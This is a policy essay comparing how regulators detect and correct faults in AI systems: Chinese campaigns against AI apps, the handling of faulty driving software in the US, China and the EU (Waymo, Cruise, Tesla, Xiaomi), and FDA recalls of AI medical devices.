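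Some corrections were technical. The Zhejiang office had companies improve how their models judge meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check that a change has not brought back an old fault. Guangdong combined technical checks with visits and summonses. Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI apps had labelled their content and completed their filings.

The second phase turned to what people do with AI. According to the notice in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), by 2 September it had led to the removal of 5.61 million pieces of content and action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Of the seven types of example in the notice, six are about people who posted AI-made material or promoted AI tools, beginning with accounts that had rewritten classic novels such as *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* for clicks. Only the seventh is about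 AI products themselves. Several platforms had agents whose profiles or conversations contained pornography or other material harmful to minors. The notice lists warnings, fines, removal from stores and closure for platforms that refused to make corrections, but does not specify which platform received which penalty.

### Speed and reach against investigation

The argument for this approach is that it can remove a dangerous product from use quickly. One regulator can act against the company that trained the model, the platform where people share its output, and the store that distributes the app. The September notice names companies of all three kinds, from Baidu to the phone maker vivo, and describes what each changed. If a model turned out to be helping people make weapons, the CAC could press all of them at once, without first working out which agency was responsible.

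Chinese supporters of the companion rules also value their effect on product design. Chen Liang, who heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that the rules will push companies away from maximising the time people spend with a chatbot. Guo (2026) quotes him in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, along with Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who wants more detailed supervision and better coordination between departments.

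The July closures are mixed evidence for the model. They show that a new rule can change the country's largest services within a day. But the companies were avoiding legal risk, and nobody had shown that each of the closed characters was dangerous. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Song and Wen that high compliance costs and uncertainty were the main reasons. People disagree about what counts as "emotional" interaction, so some companies chose to switch everything off. The closures also hurt users. One who said they were a minor complained that the app had restricted, without warning, a custom companion they had paid for.

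The legal scholars Dong and Wang also find the definitions unsatisfactory. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), they criticise the rules for not making clear which companies in the supply chain owe which duties, and for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable. They would take a user's mental state into account. This matters for incident response because the rules single out pensioners for extra help, though an isolated 35-year-old with severe depression may be in more danger than a pensioner in good mental health.

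Companies can also fake compliance easily. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told Zhong that pop-up reminders and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has done its duty. Yao would judge a platform by whether its design encourages dependence and whether the company acts effectively once it finds a risk. An inspector can check for a pop-up in a minute but would need months of conversation logs to assess either of those.

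Foreign researchers have mostly criticised the weight that officials give to controlling speech. Bit Wise finds that pre-launch tests concentrate on forbidden content, which fits the later enforcement record, where celebrity gossip and altered novels appear beside sexual material sent to children. The tools for controlling speech can also protect people. A filter that can stop a chatbot from discussing a banned subject can also stop it from explaining how to make a poison, and officials can delist an app because it is dangerous as well as for its politics. But the choice of target determines where inspectors spend their time, and the count of 5.61 million deleted items does not show how many people the campaign protected.

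The pace of the campaign leaves little time for investigation. Fourteen thousand products in roughly three months is about a thousand a week. At that rate officials can establish that an app is unregistered or produces pornography, but they can hardly trace why each model failed. In the notices, most of the letters in the offending products' names are masked. The notices also omit the causes of the faults and whether anyone tested the corrections, so another developer with the same fault would learn almost nothing from them. The 30-day reviews of cybersecurity incidents should contain much better information, but they go to the authorities, and the measures do not require anyone to publish them.

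A campaign also focuses on the problems that officials chose for that phase. A fault that emerges between phases, or that nobody thought to include, has to wait for ordinary supervision. The annual reviews in the companion rules may make oversight steadier, but they only began this year.

Other countries share China's weakness at learning from incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and others, assessed 24 countries. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report identifies review after an incident as one of the clearest gaps, and recommends turning individual findings into lessons for other platforms and countries.

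People who have been harmed have a more immediate interest in an investigation. *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (Cui Jingzi, 2026) argues that the companion rules need better-coordinated remedies for injured users. A rectification order may make a chatbot safer for other children, but it does not compensate a child who has already been harmed or give her parents the evidence to show what went wrong.

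## How are faulty driving systems recalled in the United States, China and Europe?

Car regulators leave a much fuller record of failures than China's internet campaigns do. A recall file usually gives the number of vehicles, the defect and the remedy, and an American file often also shows what the company knew and when.

The files cover two kinds of software. Driver assistance, known in the industry as Level 2, can steer and brake, but a human driver must keep watching the road. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some places or conditions.

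### The American route from crash report to recall

NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, so it depends on hearing about faults afterwards. For driving software, its main tool is the Standing General Order, which has required named companies to report crashes since 2021. The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025.

The order covers a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. The company must report the crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving cars, it must also report within five days any crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow, and many less serious crashes go into a monthly report. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a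 lawsuit, even if it has not yet checked the facts. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order requires a report only when there is physical contact, so a company has nothing to report if its robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and touches nobody. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses because they would increase the burden on companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*). It estimates the present burden at 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs across the industry. There is clearly room for more reporting, though near misses are so much more common than crashes that the total could rise steeply. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash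 reporting program* criticizes the amended order for doing little about companies that fail to report crashes it already covers.

If the reports, complaints or press stories suggest a defect, the case can go through five steps:

1. NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation to find out how common and how serious the problem is. It aims to finish within eight months.
2. If it needs more evidence, it opens an engineering analysis, with a target of 18 months.
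3. The maker decides that a safety defect exists and files a recall report. NHTSA can also order a recall, but Waymo, Cruise and Tesla all filed their own.
4. The maker provides the remedy.
5. If there are signs that the remedy failed, NHTSA can open a recall query, again with a target of eight months.

NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives the target times, but the agency has often missed such targets. Motor1's *Feds fault NHTSA on deadline failures* reports that government auditors sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had taken longer than their targets. The targets were shorter then, at 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and a year for the full analysis.

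A maker must file a report within five working days of deciding that a defect is related to safety. Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the report must identify the affected products, describe the defect and the remedy, and list the main events behind the decision. The rule doesn't limit how long the maker may take to decide, so weeks can pass before the five days begin.

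### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. According to the recall report Waymo later sent to NHTSA, this combination meant that the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

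The first known failure came on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet received the new software. Waymo's monitoring detected it, but the company only later understood what had happened. A failure in Atlanta on the same date became public through local television, as Michigan Public (2025) reports. The car stopped, then drove around the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off.

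NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the opening summary, lists one report, from the media, and none from the manufacturer. The agency reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably driven around a stopped school bus before.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release. The last cars received it on 17 November, 56 days after the first known failure. That is quick for a car defect, but school runs continued for about two months before every car was repaired.

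The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings. The five late ones mentioned earlier happened after Waymo reassured the district in a letter of 5 November, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo had only begun the update that day, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials also pointed to at least three passings after the update was complete.

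The district asked Waymo to stop driving near its schools when children were arriving or leaving. Axios reported that Waymo refused because it believed its updated cars already handled school buses better than human drivers do. The service did not depend on federal approval, so it continued while NHTSA investigated.

On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo twelve sets of questions in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, it asked for the software version, the role of remote staff, and video starting at least 30 seconds before the violation. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number NHTSA can use to calculate a failure rate.

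Waymo filed its recall report a week later. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus, for a different reason. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. The NTSB, which investigates accidents and recommends improvements but cannot order a recall, has not yet given a probable cause.

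Five human drivers passed the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with people. But each of those drivers made a separate mistake, while a software fault or a badly worded question to remote staff can cause the same mistake in thousands of cars. Texas law also requires every driver to stop, regardless of what other drivers do.

The January case also shows a limit of recalls. Waymo's recall covers one defect, in how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying put. The update may have removed that defect completely and still left cars passing buses because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The recall report describes only the removal of the defect, but parents in Austin care whether cars still pass buses.

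On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but did not give the total. If it counted all of Austin's cases, at least 14 came before the update, so the total must be more than 28.

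Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because somebody has to record a violation and decide to issue a citation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. If NHTSA meets its eight-month target, it will reach a conclusion in July 2027, about 20 months after the update it is checking.

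### Restricting where the cars drive

A software repair can take weeks to write and test, but a company that owns its fleet can keep the cars off dangerous roads within hours. Waymo did this on 20 April 2026 by changing its maps and weather rules to avoid places where fast roads were likely to flood. An empty car had detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and driven into it. Waymo then recalled 3,791 driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

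These limits were an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed in May. NHTSA replied that the company must describe the final remedy in an amended report.

The recalled software dated back to March 2022, so vehicles had probably been driving with the weakness for up to four years before this flood revealed it and led to the recall.

Another recall that spring shows how such restrictions can fail. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and deal with the root causes.

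NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives this history and covers 3,871 systems. The first measures dealt with closures in general, but in May some cars steered into the construction zone to avoid other hazards. A fault can also repeat quickly in a fleet that shares its software, as it did with the seven failures in one day.

Waymo had five working days to report each recall after deciding on it. The dates printed on its reports indicate that it took six working days for the school-bus recall, eight for the flood recall and seven for the construction recall, although some of these dates may belong to revised versions. A few days' delay makes little difference when the cars already have a remedy or a restriction, but it would matter more if the maker could not contain the fault remotely.

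### What Cruise left out

Waymo's reports are useful only if they are complete. In 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, filed incomplete reports.

On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misjudged the collision, and the car tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

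According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the company's first crash reports to NHTSA described the impact but omitted the dragging. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and they did not describe the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part of the video before the car moved again.

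The omission hid the information an engineer would need. The dragging revealed a defect that could injure someone else after a minor crash, but leaving it out made the case look like an unavoidable collision caused by a human driver.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. The state could act quickly because driverless cars need its permission to operate, and it could withdraw that permission without waiting for a federal defect investigation. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. On 7 November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

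The fines came much later, in 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November it also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had spent billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise more, because it could not run the business without them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

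California objected to what Cruise had withheld as well as to the danger of its cars. A regulator that wants candid reports has to treat concealment more severely than the accident itself, and withdrawing Cruise's permits had that effect, even though other companies that report honestly may also lose their permits.

### Tesla's two million cars

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in August 2021, after cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency examined whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers watching the road. This is harder to establish than a software error like Waymo's, because Tesla can argue that the driver ignored its instructions.

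In December 2023, more than two years into an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars, almost all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation. An over-the-air update added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed to respond could temporarily lose access to the automated steering function.

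NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had examined 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to play a part. At the same time, it opened a recall query because further crashes had occurred in updated cars and its own early tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

This last problem does not arise with a robotaxi fleet. Waymo owns its cars and can check that each one has the new software. Tesla can send an update to every car, but if the driver can switch part of it off, a completion rate of 100 per cent does not mean the fault has gone.

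The query also shows why somebody should test a remedy aimed at human behaviour. Engineers can run Waymo's software past a simulated bus repeatedly. But to learn whether a louder warning keeps tired drivers alert, NHTSA needs to watch drivers or wait for crash data, and people may die while it waits.

### Updates and recalls in China

Chinese regulators have more control over updates from the start. In February 2025 MIIT, which approves car models, and SAMR, which supervises recalls, issued a joint notice on cars with driver assistance and over-the-air updates. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes four kinds of update.

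| Update | What the maker must do first |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File a record |
| Changes those parameters | Obtain a permit for the changed product and file a record |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

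The parameters now include details of the driver-assistance system, its sensors and how it interacts with the driver. If a repair changes any of the main parameters, production cannot resume until the maker has a permit for the change.

SAMR evaluates the filings and inspects how makers carry out updates, to stop them from presenting a safety repair as a routine improvement without disclosing the defect. The United States has no equivalent filing for each update, so NHTSA has to detect hidden repairs through complaints, crash reports or petitions. In one petition now before NHTSA, the petitioner alleges that Ford released a software patch for an engine fault without recalling the vehicles.

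This control can delay urgent repairs. If a repair changes one of the listed parameters, the maker may have to wait for a permit while cars with the old software stay on the road. Makers must also tell owners what an update will change and get their confirmation before installing it. This respects the owner's choice, but an owner who ignores the message keeps the defective software.

The notice also introduced crash reporting, with tighter deadlines than NHTSA's. A maker has 48 hours to report an accident that occurred while driver assistance was in use, or 24 hours if the accident injured or killed someone or had a large effect on the public. According to CMS, the time is counted from the accident, whereas NHTSA counts from when the company learns of it.

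Makers must also send quarterly reports of safety-related events short of an accident, such as the system switching itself off after a failure. These reports include how many cars have the system and how far they have driven with it on. If companies report honestly, Chinese officials can compare failure rates between models and spot a problem before anyone is hurt. NHTSA's crash order does not let American officials do either. However, CMS found the reports' format unclear. The reports also go to the two regulators, so outsiders cannot use them to check a company's claims.

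The notice contains no penalties of its own. Under the general recall rules, a maker that refuses to cooperate with a defect investigation can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or about $140,000, and in a severe case can lose its licence. The fine is trivial for a large carmaker, so the serious threat is losing its licence.

### What Xiaomi's recall establishes

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its highway assistance on when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within a few seconds of the warning.

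Xiaomi issued a software recall of the SU7 on 19 September, just under six months after the crash. According to SAMR's notice, with highway assistance on, the car may in some circumstances not adequately recognise, warn of or handle "extreme special scenarios", which increases the risk of a collision if the driver does not step in promptly.

The recall notice establishes that the standard SU7 had a safety defect in the function that was on before the crash. The defect also sounds like the problem in Xiaomi's own account, a late warning of an unusual obstacle at high speed. But the notice does not mention the crash. It does not establish that the defect caused the deaths, that an earlier warning would have saved the students, or that the updated software would have avoided the barrier. It is reasonable to suspect a link, but a court would need far more evidence to find one.

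Other carmakers could learn more from a file like Waymo's. Waymo named the software release that introduced its fault, explained the faulty decision and gave the date of each internal meeting. The Chinese notice does not specify which scenarios Xiaomi's car handled badly or when the company discovered the problem, so another carmaker could not use it to check its own software for the same weakness.

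Tesla's recalls allow a closer comparison because the fault was much the same in the United States and China. In January 2024, less than a month after the American recall, SAMR announced that Tesla would recall about 1.6 million cars in China because drivers might misuse the steering assistance. The remedy was again an over-the-air update with more warnings. China obtained the update quickly, and probably benefited from NHTSA's two years of work on the problem. But the Chinese notice includes no analysis of crashes, so anyone who wants to know why the cars needed the update has to read the American file.

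China also began to set minimum standards for driver assistance systems. Two days before the Xiaomi recall, MIIT published a draft mandatory national standard and invited comments until mid-November 2025. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and would require tests of how the systems handle obstacles. It would apply to newly approved models from 1 January 2027.

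A standard like this could prevent some recalls, because a car that reacts too late would fail the test before it went on sale. It would help less with the unusual scenarios in the Xiaomi notice, since test designers can only include scenarios they have thought of.

### Approval and recall in the EU

Under a 2018 EU regulation, a national authority such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves each type of car, and the approval is valid throughout the EU. A maker that learns of a serious risk must correct it and tell the authority that approved the car. National authorities can restrict sales or order a recall. The European Commission can order corrections across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle, a power it gained after Volkswagen used software to cheat emissions tests for years.

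The EU applies UN Regulation No. 156 to software updates. The manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates and must check whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before releasing the update. An identification number links the car's software to its approval, which could help an investigator establish which approved version a car was running. However, an update that doesn't change the approved features does not need a new number.

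In 2022, Germany's KBA used these powers on a software fault, though not one in a driving system. It announced a recall of about 59,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars worldwide because of a fault in eCall, which automatically contacts the emergency services after a serious crash. It is fairly easy to show that eCall does not work, because it is compulsory and its function is specified. A car that usually stops for school buses is harder to judge against an approval, because it may have passed every test the authority set.

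### Who found the faults and who checked the repairs

The table compares the main cases. The times are not strictly comparable, because for some cases only the date of the crash or the official investigation is public.

| Case | Who noticed | Time to a correction | What is public about the cause | Who checked the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | Waymo, local television, the Austin school district | 56 days from first known failure | Faulty decision, software release and dated history | The school district, then NHTSA |
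| Waymo, flooded roads | Waymo | Same day, by restricting where cars drove | Short description and dated history | NHTSA asked for details of the final remedy |
| Cruise, dragging | Cruise, which left it out of its first reports | 36 days from crash to recall | Faulty decision and estimated rate | The cars were already off the road |
| Tesla, Autopilot | NHTSA, from crashes | 28 months from start of investigation | Analysis of 956 crashes | NHTSA, through tests and crash data |
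| Xiaomi, highway assistance | Not public | 174 days from the fatal crash to the recall notice | One general sentence | Not public |

The companies that corrected faults fastest owned the cars, recorded what the cars did and could change them remotely. Waymo found the cause of its school-bus fault in weeks, which an outside regulator probably could not have done. This is a good reason to leave the first response to the company.

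The Waymo case weakens the argument for letting a company decide when a problem is over. Waymo had data on every trip and believed the update had worked. The Austin school district had no special knowledge of AI, but it had cameras on its buses and a reason to keep checking.

Few victims have cameras to record what happened, as school buses do on their stop arms, and a pedestrian who only had to jump out of the way may never learn that the software was at fault. For ordinary cars, NHTSA relies heavily on reports from owners. In October 2026 it opened a recall query about Ford Maverick pickups whose rear-view cameras still froze after a September 2024 software recall, following five owners' complaints and further reports from Ford. An owner can see that a screen has frozen, but a robotaxi passenger looking at a phone may not notice that the car has passed a school bus.

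NHTSA could close part of this gap by requiring companies to report how often the fault recurs, and how often the cars meet the same situation, for perhaps six months after a software recall. It already asked Waymo for both figures in December 2025. Chinese regulators could do the same through the quarterly reports they already receive. This would add only modest work for a company that records every trip, and regulators would be able to tell within weeks of the update if a remedy had not worked.

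## What do recalls of AI medical devices show?

Faults in medical AI are often harder to notice than a robotaxi driving past a school bus, which any bystander can see. When software misses a tumour on a scan, the patient goes home reassured, and months may pass before anyone looks at the scan again. Patients usually can't notice such faults, so the FDA depends on hospitals and manufacturers to find them.

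The FDA had authorised about 1,600 devices that use AI by September 2026, with radiology the largest field (Mesko 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is similar to one already on sale but does not require a trial on new patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices to a registered prospective trial, which recruits patients first and then follows them. Much of the evidence on how well these devices work therefore has to come from their use after sale.

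### From a malfunction to a recall

The table gives the main deadlines, from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* and, for the last row, the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days after learning of it |
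| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days after learning of it |
| Hospital or similar facility | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days after learning of it |
| Hospital or similar facility | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days after learning of it |
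| Manufacturer | A correction or removal that reduces a risk to health | FDA | 10 working days after starting it |

The duty to report malfunctions covers some near misses, which NHTSA's crash order leaves out. But the duty applies to manufacturers, not hospitals, whose doctors are often the first to see that a result makes no sense.

These reports have long been public in a database called MAUDE. The FDA planned to move them by the end of May 2026 into a new system for all the products it regulates. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), users can search and chart device reports there going back to 1986, but companies' reporting duties stay the same.

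In the FDA's terms, a recall means removing or correcting a product that breaks the laws the agency enforces. A correction can take place where the device is, so a software patch can count. The FDA assigns each recall a class according to the danger:

- Class I: a reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: temporary or reversible harm, or only a remote probability of serious harm.
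- Class III: harm to health is unlikely.

Manufacturers start almost all recalls. The FDA can ask for one in an urgent case. If a company refuses and the device could well kill or seriously injure someone, the agency can order the company to stop distributing the device and tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can then ask for a hearing, after which the FDA may expand the order to require a recall.

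A company does not have to report an update that improves a device without reducing a risk to health. This distinction is fairly easy to make for a hip implant, but almost any gain in the accuracy of a cancer-detection model also means fewer missed cancers. A company therefore has some freedom to describe a repair as an improvement.

The FDA's checks on a finished recall are also better suited to hardware. They establish whether customers received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the recall, the company contacts all customers, a sample or none. These checks can confirm that a hospital installed a patch, but someone still has to test whether the patched model now finds what it used to miss.

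### One false negative, followed to its cause

A 2019 case shows how hard it can be to decide whether an AI device was at fault. It comes from the adverse event reports that Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), and it did not begin as a recall.

On 18 January a hospital patient had a HeartFlow Analysis, a test for heart disease, and received a negative result. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the first result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart. HeartFlow reported the event as an injury. It then investigated and found that one of its analysts had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly.

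If the software had been at fault, HeartFlow would have had to correct it and report the correction within ten working days of starting it. The FDA would have assigned the recall a class, reviewed the company's plan for reaching its customers and closed the recall once satisfied that the company had made all reasonable efforts. A patch would have protected only future patients. Earlier patients might have received false reassurance from the same version, and finding them would have meant reviewing old results. The FDA's definition of a correction could cover such a review, because it includes monitoring patients.

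HeartFlow's own explanation may well be right, but regulators and researchers currently mostly have to accept such reports without checking them. Babic and colleagues therefore want independent investigations of serious injuries and deaths.

### Changing a model under a plan approved in advance

A manufacturer that finds a fault in its model may need the FDA's permission before it can release a changed version. It can avoid that wait if its original application included a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the application. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and release them, and their likely effects. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission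 each time.

A model that detects bleeding on brain scans might do badly on images from a new type of scanner. If the plan covers retraining for new scanners and sets the accuracy the new version must reach, the company can retrain and test the model, then release it as soon as it passes. Without a plan, hospitals might have to keep using the weaker model or switch it off while the FDA reviews the change. Chinese carmakers can face a similar wait when a repair changes a parameter the regulator has approved.

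A plan is least useful for faults that nobody foresaw, which are often the ones that lead to a recall. It also moves some of the checking from the FDA to the company, and retraining that fixes a fault on one scanner can make results worse on another. A plan does not appear to excuse the company from reporting, because the FDA's list of exemptions does not include changes made under one. The company should therefore still report a change that reduces a risk to health to the FDA within ten working days.

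### Sixty recalled devices

The most widely cited figures on AI device recalls come from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025). In November 2024, the researchers searched the FDA's recall database for each of the 950 AI devices the agency had authorised. They found that 60 devices, or 6.3 per cent, had 182 recall events between them. A recall that covered three devices counted as three events.

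| Main cause, according to the manufacturer | Recall events | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4 per cent) came within a year of authorisation, about double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4 per cent is a share of recalls, and only about 3.4 per cent of the devices had a recall in their first year. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. Some companies may have finished the repair long before the FDA closed the file, but outsiders cannot tell which.

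Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose summaries reported none (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly listed companies as for those from private companies. Listed companies made about half of the devices but had 91.8 per cent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early.

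A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

### Does missing validation cause recalls?

Better testing before sale might have prevented many of these recalls, but a comparison of this kind can't prove it, because the companies that tested their devices may differ from the others in many ways. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the clearance period and the medical specialty, but not for how much hospitals used each device. A widely used device has more chances to fail than one that few clinics bought, and a large listed company probably has more staff looking for faults. A device may have no recalls because it is safe or because nobody has looked for faults in it.

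Recall rates also differ between devices with and without hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. Companies had recalled 12.1 per cent of the devices that combine software with a machine, but only 2.1 per cent of the standalone programs. Some recalls of AI devices therefore probably concern a cable, a pump or ordinary code rather than the AI.

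The link between missing clinical evidence and recalls was weaker in this study. Among devices with a published clinical study, 2.6 per cent had a recall, compared with 7.8 per cent of those without one. After adjusting for hardware and many other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's chance of a recall within a year was 3.7 per cent with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap heavily. For devices whose documents were unclear about whether there had been a study, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times as high, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no link.

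That model may also understate the benefit of testing. It adjusts for problems that people reported after sale, such as wrong outputs. If poor testing causes those problems, which then lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of testing's effect from the estimate. The statistical method also pulls weak associations towards zero to avoid false positives among more than 30 variables.

I would not rest the case for clinical testing on recall figures, in other words, and regulators do not need to.

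 A model that nobody has tried on new patients has an unknown accuracy, whatever its recall record.

### Faults that no single patient reveals

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a glucose monitor for home use, account for 594 of the reports, though their makers may just be more diligent about reporting. Both recorded deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and in both cases the report indicated no link to the device. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

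The reports also lack basic details. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 73 per cent do not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for devices in general. Location matters for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

More complete forms would still miss some of the most important failures. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an 80 per cent chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 have it. The model is badly wrong, since about 80 would be ill if its predictions were accurate. But no individual result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80 per cent chance of the disease may still be healthy. The fault appears only when somebody compares the predictions with the diagnoses of the whole group.

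The same is true when accuracy falls in a new population. The mix of patients may change, as when a hospital uses a diabetes model trained on obese younger men for older men who are not obese. Or the relationship between symptoms and disease may change, so that a pattern that once pointed to illness no longer does. Neither change is an adverse event under the FDA's rules. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and nobody has to report that.

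Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on how the model performs and on changes to training data and conditions of use. Manufacturers would have difficulty getting the performance data. Waymo can check its own camera footage to see whether a car passed a school bus, but a company that sells scan-reading software needs to know what a biopsy found six months later, which is in the hospital's records. Quarterly reporting would probably work only if hospitals had to share the outcomes.

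### What the FDA has done about it

The FDA has recognised the problem, but so far mainly in drafts and consultations. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, the agency recommends that manufacturers have a plan to monitor performance after sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency listed the final version among its priorities for the following 12 months.

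The FDA also asked for comments on how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to the lawyer Malek. The American Hospital Association urged the agency to adapt adverse event reporting to faults such as unstable algorithms, the trade magazine 24x7 reported.

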